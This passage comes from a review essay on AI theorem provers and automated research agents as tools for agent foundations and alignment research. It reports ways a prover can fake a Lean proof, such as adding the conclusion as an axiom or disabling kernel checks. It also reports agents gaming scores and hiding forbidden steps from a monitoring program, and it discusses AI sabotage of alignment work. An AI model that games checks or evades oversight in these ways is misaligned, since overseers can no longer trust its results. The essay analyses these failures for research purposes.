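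The result about topics needs even more care. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that science studies, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science as it is with science as it would have been without AI. Adding a narrow batch of papers to a much larger and more varied literature doesn't narrow the whole literature unless the people who wrote them would otherwise have worked on more unusual subjects. That may well happen, but this comparison can't show it. Some of the gap may also come from shared vocabulary, since the software could rate two papers that both describe training a neural network as similar even if one is about rocks and the other about proteins.

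A newer study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), is more positive. It finds that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty and receive more citations in the short and long term. The results depend heavily on how researchers use AI, and work that adapts it to a particular field scores especially high on one of the novelty measures. This study is also correlational, and it misses uses of AI that leave no trace in the published record. Both studies can be right, because papers can each contain something new and still concentrate on the same few subjects.

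### Why a tool might widen one field and narrow another

The studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. In the Kinect study, Furman and Teodoridis counted the topics that each researcher covered. If a thousand engineers from different fields all take up motion sensing, each engineer's work becomes more varied even as the group's work becomes more alike. The newcomers covered 36 percent more topics than the researchers they were matched with, even excluding their motion-sensing papers, but the study didn't measure whether computer science as a whole had become more varied.

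The tools also removed different obstacles. Kinect and the mouse agreements helped people who already had a problem to work on but could not afford, or legally use, the tool that might solve it. One newcomer had worked on sound waves before Kinect and afterwards combined audio and video to detect seizures in infants. When people like that get access, they bring their old subjects with them. High entry costs especially discourage people who only want to try an idea, since most such ideas fail.

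Murray and colleagues have a simple model of why this matters most in universities. Suppose that the practical next step in a project succeeds with probability p and is then worth V. A researcher wants to take that step with probability α and otherwise would rather follow an idea of their own. A university pays a salary R and lets the researcher choose. A company insists on the practical step, and has to pay an extra (1 − α)z to make up for the lost freedom, where z is how much the researcher dislikes doing the less attractive work. The expected returns are:

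- University: αpV − R
- Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The company does better by (1 − α)(pV − z), which is positive only if pV is greater than z. An early idea has many steps left, so its expected value is low and it is better left to a university. Some researchers there will ignore the practical step and start something else, and cheap access to tools gives them more to start with.

The AI methods that Hao and colleagues found most often, such as support vector machines and convolutional networks, learn from examples, so they are most useful where somebody has already collected a lot of data. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for where AI had spread. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference, but the availability of data did. A tool like this can be free to everyone and still pull people towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Language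 models may depend less on data that a field has collected for itself, but Hao and colleagues' preliminary results for the years of generative AI resemble the older pattern.

### What carries over to a field of eight people

Kinect raised specialists' output by 9 percent. The same increase among the eight researchers McAleese counted in agent foundations would add less than one researcher's work. A large gain would have to come from newcomers, and the Kinect study is a poor guide to that because Kinect made one subject easier relative to others. An AI theorem prover makes proofs easier in every branch of mathematics, so it gives a mathematician no new reason to choose agent foundations over number theory.

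Agent foundations also has few people kept out by the cost of equipment, since the work needs so little. The barriers are salaries, the difficulty of the questions, and perhaps mathematical skill. A prover could have an effect like Kinect's on the skill barrier, by letting someone with a good idea about agents but little training in logic get a proof without years of study. They would still need to know what to prove. In Teodoridis's study, outsiders came in through people with broad knowledge, and a field as small as agent foundations may not have many such people to spare.

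Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI had fewer junior scientists, averaging 1.99 compared with 2.89 for teams without AI. That could suit a group that can't afford assistants, but it would be bad for the field if assistants are how it gets its next researchers.

Formal verification is closer to both natural experiments. People in neighbouring fields already write software and might want proofs about it, much as biologists already wanted the mice. The mouse study is especially relevant to access. If a company restricts the use of a very good prover, opening it up could bring in new people and new questions without any technical advance. But thousands of scientists were ready to use the mice, and far fewer people are trying to prove things about AI systems.

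Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, so their figures don't apply directly to either agenda, but the concern about data might still apply. For a prover, the nearest equivalent to that data is probably the definitions and theorems already written in Lean, and a new theory of agency starts with very few of them. If provers work best where the Lean libraries are large, they will help established mathematics first.

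It would also be very hard to repeat these studies on agent foundations. Furman and Teodoridis had data on more than 20,000 specialists and newcomers, and Murray and colleagues had data on half a million citations. In a group of eight, one person finishing a long paper or losing a grant could change the year's output by more than any effect in either study.

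## What AI theorem provers can do in Lean, what they cost and who pays

Most AI provers for Lean work in the same cycle as the coding agent in the Galois post, using Lean's error messages to repair each attempt. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, reduced this cycle to its essentials in a program called AxProverBase:

1. A model reads the theorem, searches Lean's mathematical library if it needs to, and writes a proof.
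2. Lean compiles the proof and returns any error messages.
3. If the proof compiles, a second model checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof doesn't rely on a trick.
4. After a failure, the proving model updates a short set of notes on what it has learned and goes back to step 1.

Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` that stands in for a missing piece of proof. A model can therefore outline a proof first and fill the gaps later, though the proof isn't finished until every `sorry` has been replaced.

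The error messages make the biggest difference. Requena and colleagues tested several models on 100 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. Without feedback, the models solved about 5 percent, even with 20 attempts at each problem. With up to 50 rounds of the cycle, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7 percent of PutnamBench, the full set of 672 problems. The notes helped second most, and searching the library helped less.

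When a goal is too hard to prove in one go, the model splits it into lemmas. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. The example concerns sums of two numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and one that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some positive level as N grows.

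The system guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline with four gaps. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover that it uses as a tool, filled three of them in about ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The system replaced that gap with three smaller statements. One was that some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together, another described the gaps between the sums at those sizes, and the last derived the answer. AlphaProof proved the rest after a few more edits.

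A research paper can have hundreds of interdependent statements, and changing one definition can break proofs far away. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) stores the argument as a graph of lemmas in a single file, with ordinary prose beside each Lean statement. One AI agent drafts the graph and another compares the main theorems with the paper. Others prove the lemmas whose prerequisites are ready, and a repair agent fixes faulty statements. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two recent papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A commercial prover failed on both papers after tens of hours. Anyone formalising a new theory of agency would also have to manage dependencies between statements, probably with definitions that change more often.

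### General models catch up with specialised provers

Many earlier provers were models trained specifically to write Lean. They could go out of date quickly, because Lean and its main library, Mathlib, change often. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead connected a general coding agent, Claude Code, to Lean, a theorem search tool and models from other companies. The resulting system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver, a closed system from the company Axiom Math, also solved all 12, and Aristotle, a prover from the startup Harmonic, solved 10.

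The budget was about $50 for most of the problems and about $1,000 for the hardest, which took 34 hours. Without a tool that first worked out the proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, the agent solved only four problems.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper dated 30 October, describes an even simpler system that has since done better. It gives general models a Lean file to edit, some search tools and instructions to keep going. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the system solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one run each. Extra attempts solved the last two and brought the average cost to about $18 per problem. Aleph Prover, a commercial system, had also solved all 672, at about $74 each. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for about $8 each. The Olympiad result is useful because the model came out before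 the problems did, whereas solutions to many old Putnam problems could have been in the training data.

The software around the model still matters a lot. With the same small Google model and a $20 limit per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets the model change a few lines and get the result immediately. Specialised designs also sometimes do better. The full AlphaProof Nexus system solved the problem about sums in base 3 and base 4, which h1 failed to solve in 16 attempts.

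These results strengthen the case that commercial AI progress can supply tools for alignment research. A small research group can put a general model, which businesses already pay for, into a free program like AxProverBase. It doesn't have to wait for a company to build a theorem prover, let alone one for its own subject, and its prover will improve whenever the model does.

### Open problems, counting the failures

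Competition problems have known solutions and were chosen because students could solve them in a few hours. Open problems are closer to research, but it is hard to learn much from announcements about them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Even a correct proof may not be new. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that an AI model had solved an open problem, but within hours somebody found that Paul Erdős, who had posed it, had resolved it himself in 1977. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) treats the AI-assisted solutions it lists as claims, because some may contain errors or overlap with earlier work.

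Three studies avoid much of this by reporting every problem they tried. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements from a catalogue of Erdős's problems and 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) then gave the same 492 conjectures to general models with basic tools. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. For their joint study, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős catalogue, picked 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He judged that an answer to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

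| Problems | System | Resolved | Cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | a few hundred dollars |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | about $10 |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | $10 on average |
| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) | $218 and $247 |

The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50 per attempt on the OEIS conjectures. If every failed attempt reached that limit, each resolved conjecture cost about $130 with failures included. At $300 per search, the 353 Erdős statements would have cost nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes, and the failed searches may well have cost more than $300 because they ran for longer. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate roughly $10,000 per resolution for their own set. That is cheap for an important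 mathematical result but expensive for a researcher without a grant.

The four rows also cover very different problems. The nine Erdős statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention, and 47 percent concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references. The 68 selected conjectures are much harder, and four other recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none of them.

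Astra resolved three more of the 68 in further attempts, some with larger budgets. One was probably the oldest open problem Erdős left, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, with N about half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that N can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this at a cost of $405.

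All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five resolutions. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but 172 completed attempts at 56 others resolved none of them. So a few more attempts at this price would probably not be enough for most of those 56.

AlphaProof Nexus often failed by moving the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, and telling it not to didn't help. This should worry anyone working on a new theory. In other cases it relied on "established" results that don't exist. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it succeeded mostly in subjects such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed, and that it still couldn't solve problems that needed a lot of new theory.

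In all these studies, the questions came from people or existing catalogues. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Altair's account of agent foundations is consistent with Litt's view.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The most famous claim so far has no published success rate or price. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins faster without limit while its total energy stays finite.

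According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion output tokens (word fragments). Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

International Business Times reported that nobody had yet independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. OpenAI published the Lean version, so other people can run it through the kernel, but they still have to read the formal statement to make sure it matches the prize problem. In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a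 Lean proof could contain errors.

The formalisation may matter more to small research groups than the proof does. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166 pages. The AI took 17 hours, an improvement he calls "revolutionary". His comparison is too generous to the AI, because 17 hours on a company's computers can involve a huge amount of parallel work, and the factor of 20 is a guess. But even a much smaller saving would change what a group of two or three people can attempt. In a more modest example, a mathematician and a Lean expert worked with Liu and colleagues' agent to formalise a recent paper, writing more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks of part-time work.

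### Why companies pay for this

Proving theorems about whole numbers doesn't look like a good business, and the companies' reasons for doing it must be partly inferred. One reason is that Lean can provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Lean does this automatically, so no person or other model has to judge whether an argument is sound. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. At first a model finds so few correct proofs that it has little to learn from, so some developers have a second model invent problems that the prover can only just solve.

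The reward is hard to fake, but only if the checking is careful. Adamczewski and Bloom list several ways for a model to cheat:

- It could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial.
- It could add the conclusion as an axiom.
- It could switch off the kernel's check while compiling.

They therefore used a separate program, Comparator, which compares the theorem with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. A reward like this trains a model to prove given statements, not to choose good definitions, so this motive may do little for agent foundations.

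Publicity is another reason. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, in Quanta Magazine, describes the solutions as "a series of PR coups" for technology companies. In the article, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman says the companies realised that Bloom's catalogue could serve as a benchmark. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős, it also published comments on the proof from nine leading mathematicians. OpenAI has said it won't claim the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes, so the money can't have been its motive.

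Some customers may also want verified software. Cook suggests checking that a company's security policies are consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out a financial agreement) limits how much its owner can lose. He expects these proofs to be easier than research mathematics and their value easier to calculate. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, jokes in the Simons Foundation's article that a startup founder contacts him every week. This shows interest, but not how much anyone is paying.

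Some of these motives may last longer than others. A benchmark stops being good advertising once every company can solve it, as is already happening with PutnamBench. Verified code could bring in money for much longer, and it is also closest to what formal verification needs. Agent foundations has no customers of its own, so it would depend on proving ability remaining a by-product of training better general models. That seems likely for now, but its researchers can't influence it.

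### The parts that companies did not pay for

These provers also depend on work that companies mostly didn't fund. Large gifts now pay for much of Lean's development, but for several years before them, the only person besides de Moura who added code to Lean was Sebastian Ullrich, then a student. In 2023 the two founded the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that now develops Lean. It is planned to last five years and is then supposed to become a permanent foundation like those behind the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language. Lean's funding will therefore have to be settled again around 2028, when companies that rely on Lean could decide to support the foundation.

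Mathlib is a shared library, and volunteers do much of the work of putting mathematics into Lean. The formalisation of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, moved slowly while software engineers worked on it for a few hours at weekends. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for a workshop, and a group there finished it in five eight-hour days. Later users can reuse the definitions and lemmas from projects like this.

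AI provers use Mathlib constantly. Every h1 proof imports all of it, and when Moalla and colleagues removed the tools for searching it and testing proof fragments, the number of Putnam problems solved fell from 69 to 49 out of 100. Bloom's catalogue began as a personal list. The Lean nonprofit maintains Comparator, which anyone can use. Companies have contributed too. Google DeepMind maintains an open collection of conjectures in Lean, which supplied 50 of the 68 statements in Adamczewski and Bloom's test.

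The free parts took years of work by people who cared about the subject, and researchers in agent foundations would probably have to do most of the equivalent work for their own field.

### Who can use the provers

Routine proofs are already cheap. AxProverBase averaged $12.60 per problem across several benchmarks, including failures, so a hundred lemmas of similar difficulty would cost about $1,260. The cheapest option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of about $1.08 per problem. It also proved 50 of 100 research conjectures that already had known solutions, with a limit of about 30 cents each. These costs are estimates at the usual price per token. A group with free credits from an AI company would pay less, but the open-weight results suggest that groups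 no longer need those credits for routine proofs.

People outside universities and companies have used commercial models successfully. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, were behind the mistaken Christmas announcement. Ten days later they had a solution to another Erdős problem from GPT-5.2 Pro, which they checked in Lean with Harmonic's Aristotle. They had found that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they misled it about the difficulty. Moalla and colleagues met the same obstacle, and they instruct the model not to give up just because a problem is open. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and students using public models, despite the attention from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups.

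Cheap access didn't remove the need for expertise, however. Price says he can't verify the solutions himself, and he and Barreto had to find mathematicians willing to check them. Bloom complains about 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked and that no person will ever read. Professional mathematicians can use the same models with fewer of these problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a recent solution to Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices. The mathematicians who solved it credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with an important lead, but they developed and checked the final proof themselves.

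Other restrictions are harder for outsiders to get around. Zhang and colleagues note that AxiomProver, Aristotle and another commercial prover, Gauss, are closed-source, so researchers can't inspect them or adapt them to an unusual subject. The strongest models also reach the public late. OpenAI announced Astra's first mathematical results on 1 August 2026, before releasing the model. The wait was short, since Adamczewski and Bloom could use Astra's actual prices in their September paper. Those prices were about twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The system behind the Navier–Stokes proof was still internal when OpenAI announced the result, so outsiders could download and check its proof but couldn't give the system a theorem of their own.

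## Tests of AI research assistants on open-ended and conceptual work

An AI prover can stop when Lean accepts its proof, but much of the work in agent foundations comes before there is anything to prove, and no program can check it. In the summer of 2026, two studies gave the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, research tasks with and without an automatic score, and it did far better on the tasks that had one.

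### Research with an automatic score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). Public tests for such behaviours already existed.

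For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's scores and code before trying again.

Suppose the model scores s₀ on a test before training and s₁ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1. The method has then closed this fraction of the gap:

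(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.6. So an agent couldn't do well by working on one test and neglecting the others. Using several tests mattered because when agents worked towards only one, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests. The scoring program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

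For all ten behaviours, the top method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for more testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the behaviours but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

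In a second comparison, thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because people had already chosen the behaviours, decided what would count as deception or sycophancy, and built several tests of each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards if nobody has built a test for a failure.

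Some agents cheated even when their work was scored. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a lucky result. A few tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans.

### Research that experts had to judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents a question from a finished but unpublished paper and asked researchers who had worked on that paper to review the answer. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a much weaker test. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

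Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when tabular data given to a model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra credit for GPUs and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Eleven collaborators had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

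The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had first tried, but gave them up after small, inconclusive experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours, rejected them all, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to infer from a few failures that a detector was impossible.

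The agents also had AI reviewers to consult. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

This study covers two papers, and its reviewers were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had their own approach to the question, and co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews so that other experts could check them. When they repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, most of the failures recurred, though this agent did find realistic data to test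 on. They plan to try stronger models, so the result could soon be out of date.

### Why the same model did so differently

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Reasonable experts may disagree about the answer to a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper's results imply.

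In the study by Chen and colleagues, a bad idea wasted half an hour and the score showed it was bad, so an agent with mediocre judgement could still do well by trying many ideas. In the shadow evaluations, a bad decision on the first day affected all the later work. The agents got plenty of feedback, but it was prose that mixed serious objections with minor ones. Knowing from a review that a paper is weak also gives little idea of whether starting again would produce a better one.

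The two studies also set different standards, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how well a score reflects the quality of research. Chen and colleagues asked for a higher score than people had achieved with a single untested idea, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. Nobody knows how the methods from the first study would have fared with the reviewers in the second.

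Choosing a definition of agency is more like the tasks in the shadow evaluations, but it is harder to check, because no experiment can show that a definition is right in the way that new data can show whether a detector works. Still, a shadow evaluation would suit agent foundations quite well. Researchers with an unpublished result could give an AI agent their original question and grade its answer, and they wouldn't need GPUs. No such test has turned up. In a field this small, the main constraint would probably be reviewers' time.

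### A system that can change the question

In theoretical work, a failed proof often means the question needs to change. *VALG* is an attempt to automate such changes in machine learning theory, the mathematical study of what learning programs can and can't do. An open question in this field may leave out details such as how the data arise, what the learner can see and how to measure its errors. Researchers usually settle these details while they look for a proof.

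The system first surveys the literature and picks several angles on the question. For each one it writes an exact setting and a target theorem, then draws a graph of the lemmas that would lead from the assumptions to the theorem. It checks that the lemmas fit together before it tries to prove any of them. If a proof fails, the system looks for the cause in one of three places:

- If a step of the derivation is wrong, it repairs that step.
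- If the lemmas don't add up to the theorem, it redesigns the graph.
- If the theorem itself is the obstacle, it starts a new branch with a weaker or altered theorem, and records how that theorem relates to the original question.

The record is meant to catch cases where a system can't prove what it was asked to prove, so it proves something easier and presents that as the answer. A single extra assumption can make the problem easier in this way, for example by taking for granted the property that made it hard.

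The developers ran the system on nine parts of five open problems from COLT 2026, a conference on learning theory. The system produced 22 theorems that passed its own review. In two of the nine runs, a theorem covered the whole original problem. The other seven runs produced special cases, results about restricted methods, or theorems that depend on unproved conditions.

Those figures depend on the system's internal AI reviewers, so they are much weaker evidence than a Lean-verified proof or a verdict from the people who posed the problems. One encouraging sign is that the system labelled its seven partial results as partial. A researcher in agent foundations could use a tool that identifies the extra assumptions needed to prove a claim. But *VALG* compares each new theorem with a problem that somebody else has already stated, which it can't do if the researcher doesn't yet have the right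 question.

### What researchers report

Altair's 2025 post *Agent foundations* helps explain why his subject is awkward for AI tools. In ordinary science, a theory has to fit observations and predict new ones. In mathematics, a theorem has to follow from the axioms, but it doesn't have to describe the world. Altair is trying to understand something in the world by almost purely mathematical means, so neither check is enough for him. He thinks the information he needs is already available, just as axioms already determine whether a conjecture is true, and that what's missing is understanding. He continually uses his own beliefs about how the ideas might eventually apply to real agents to guide which mathematics he pursues.

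An AI prover can't use that guidance unless he writes it down, and he says these ideas are "not well-communicated". If his critics are right that a theory of agency should also apply to current AI models, agent foundations could become easier to automate, because an AI agent can continuously run cheap experiments on a language model.

Reports of actual use are few and anecdotal. One researcher, replying to the March 2026 question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, wrote that Claude Code had "mediocre taste" but was good at quickly producing simple empirical tests.

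A more favourable example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from October. It treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game, and asks how they can reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. The author wrote it during an extension of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor, and says the mathematics "was developed with substantial AI assistance". This shows that someone found AI useful for theory in a neighbouring subject, but not that the theory is good.

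The two reports are seven months and several new models apart, but they also describe different jobs, so they aren't good evidence of a trend. The complaint in March was about taste, and a model can help a great deal with the mathematics while still having mediocre taste.

### Carlsmith's argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, Joe Carlsmith argues that AI could eventually do the conceptual part of alignment research too. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

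1. Making superintelligent AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and there may not be much time.
2. Human researchers are slow and few. If AI speeds up AI development while safety research stays at human speed, safety will fall behind.
3. AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts would help close that gap. Building them should be easier than building a safe superintelligence directly.
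4. To get good research out of such systems, people have to be able to tell good work from bad.
5. People judge experiments and mathematics fairly well, so AI should be able to take over alignment research that resembles ordinary science.
6. A great deal of automated experimental work could then improve the methods for judging everything else.

He concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating the whole field. This depends on having enough time and money, and on either preventing AI systems from deliberately sabotaging the work or getting good research from them despite it.

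The fifth step relies on a division into three kinds of work. In the easiest kind, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", the question is whether some measurement improved, as in Chen and colleagues' study. The second kind is normal science, in which he includes mathematics. In the third kind, conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle whether the work is good, so people have to think about it and argue. His examples include attempts to formalise agency and to describe how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about logical facts, both of which belong to agent foundations. A paper in agent foundations can contain two kinds of work, since its theorem counts as normal science while the choice of definition is conceptual.

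Agent foundations has to rely mostly on the sixth step. Carlsmith suggests several experiments. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to check.

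All of these need an answer key at some stage. Carlsmith admits that answer keys are harder to get in philosophy, though he thinks philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusions. There may be less agreement in agent foundations, since commenters under Altair's post disagreed sharply about whether such work has any value.

Carlsmith's essay also contains the best case for commercial spillover into work that no machine can grade. Companies want AI to design products, plan business strategy and look for cancer treatments, which all involve judgements that are hard to score. He therefore expects "strong economic incentives" to solve the problem of judging such work, and alignment researchers could use the solutions. But he thinks companies may automate AI development first and get to the other sciences when little time is left.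 He also thinks conceptual alignment work may be harder to judge than anything they are paying to automate.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most serious objection, which is that AI systems could produce convincing but wrong alignment research even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. If people train a system on their own judgements, the mistakes that survive training will be the ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't be looking for them.

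Combining good papers can also lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being misleading. The probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion if those chances are independent, but one in ten if all ten rely on the same assumption and that assumption is what might be wrong. Papers from copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones they share.

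Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists eventually abandoned it because of experiments and the theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on such correction, since the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. That worry applies most directly to judgements that a particular system is safe to release. A bad definition of agency does no harm until somebody relies on it, so colleagues have longer to find the flaw. In a field of eight people, though, a convincing but wrong definition could take up much of everyone's time.

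One reply is to break a question that is hard to judge into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person decides each disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and existing methods for combining the answers don't handle their shared assumptions well.

In a related dispute in the LessWrong comments on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter argued that there will be market pressure to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because it is essential even to normal science. The commenter had found two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about one millisecond and about ten, and thought the shorter one rested on a false assumption. Repeating the experiments would never have revealed this, because each gave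 consistent results.

Carlsmith agreed about the market pressure, and pointed out that once somebody has suggested the explanation, experiments can test it. The commenter then raised the harder case of an AI system that says a paper isn't missing any important ideas. A person can usually check the claim that a particular idea is missing, but nobody can check that none is. The commenter had already seen language models overlook serious conceptual confusions in models he or she showed them. Carlsmith answered that a company has the same difficulty when it asks an AI system for a better way to build AI, because it can test what the system suggests but can't know what the system failed to think of. So the problem isn't peculiar to alignment, and companies have a reason to work on it, but a researcher in agent foundations still doesn't know when to trust a model that approves of a new definition.

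The shadow evaluations offer a little evidence on this point. The AI reviewers noticed serious conceptual flaws, including a claim of general impossibility based on a few failed attempts. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognise quality or would have rejected any paper. Testing this would require having them review a mix of good and bad unpublished papers.

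## Case reports: AI-written proofs in agent foundations

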